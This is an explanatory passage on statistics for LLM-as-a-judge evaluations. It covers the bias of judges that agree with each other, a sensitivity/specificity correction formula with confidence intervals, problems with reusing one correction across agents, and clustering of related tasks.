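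Judges can agree and still be biased. The panel of nine judges, for example, all made the same 51 errors. A single model's repeated answers to a question can also agree and be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people each collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI models, using overlapping sets of questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

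Measuring bias requires some outside standard, usually human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical correction from medical testing. Let q₁ be the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p̂ of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

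$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% then scores 60% on average. With 1,000 answers, the naive interval is 57% to 63%, and adding more answers would only narrow it around the wrong value. In simulations of this judge, Lee and colleagues found that at most levels of true accuracy the naive interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

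The corrected interval must also include the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. With 100 human-labeled answers of each kind, the interval in this example is about ±10 points. Having humans grade a random sample of 200 of the model's answers instead would give about ±7 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. The correction becomes worthwhile with more accurate judges or easier tasks.

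Reusing q₀ and q₁ for another model assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on that model's answers. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated four agents whose trajectories differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Applying one shared correction to all four gave intervals that covered the true value 1.6% of the time on average, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Correcting each agent's estimate with human labels for a random sample of its own trajectories raised coverage to about 94–95%.

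Human labels don't make related tasks independent. Ameur and colleagues also simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false ranking in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis clustered them by repository.
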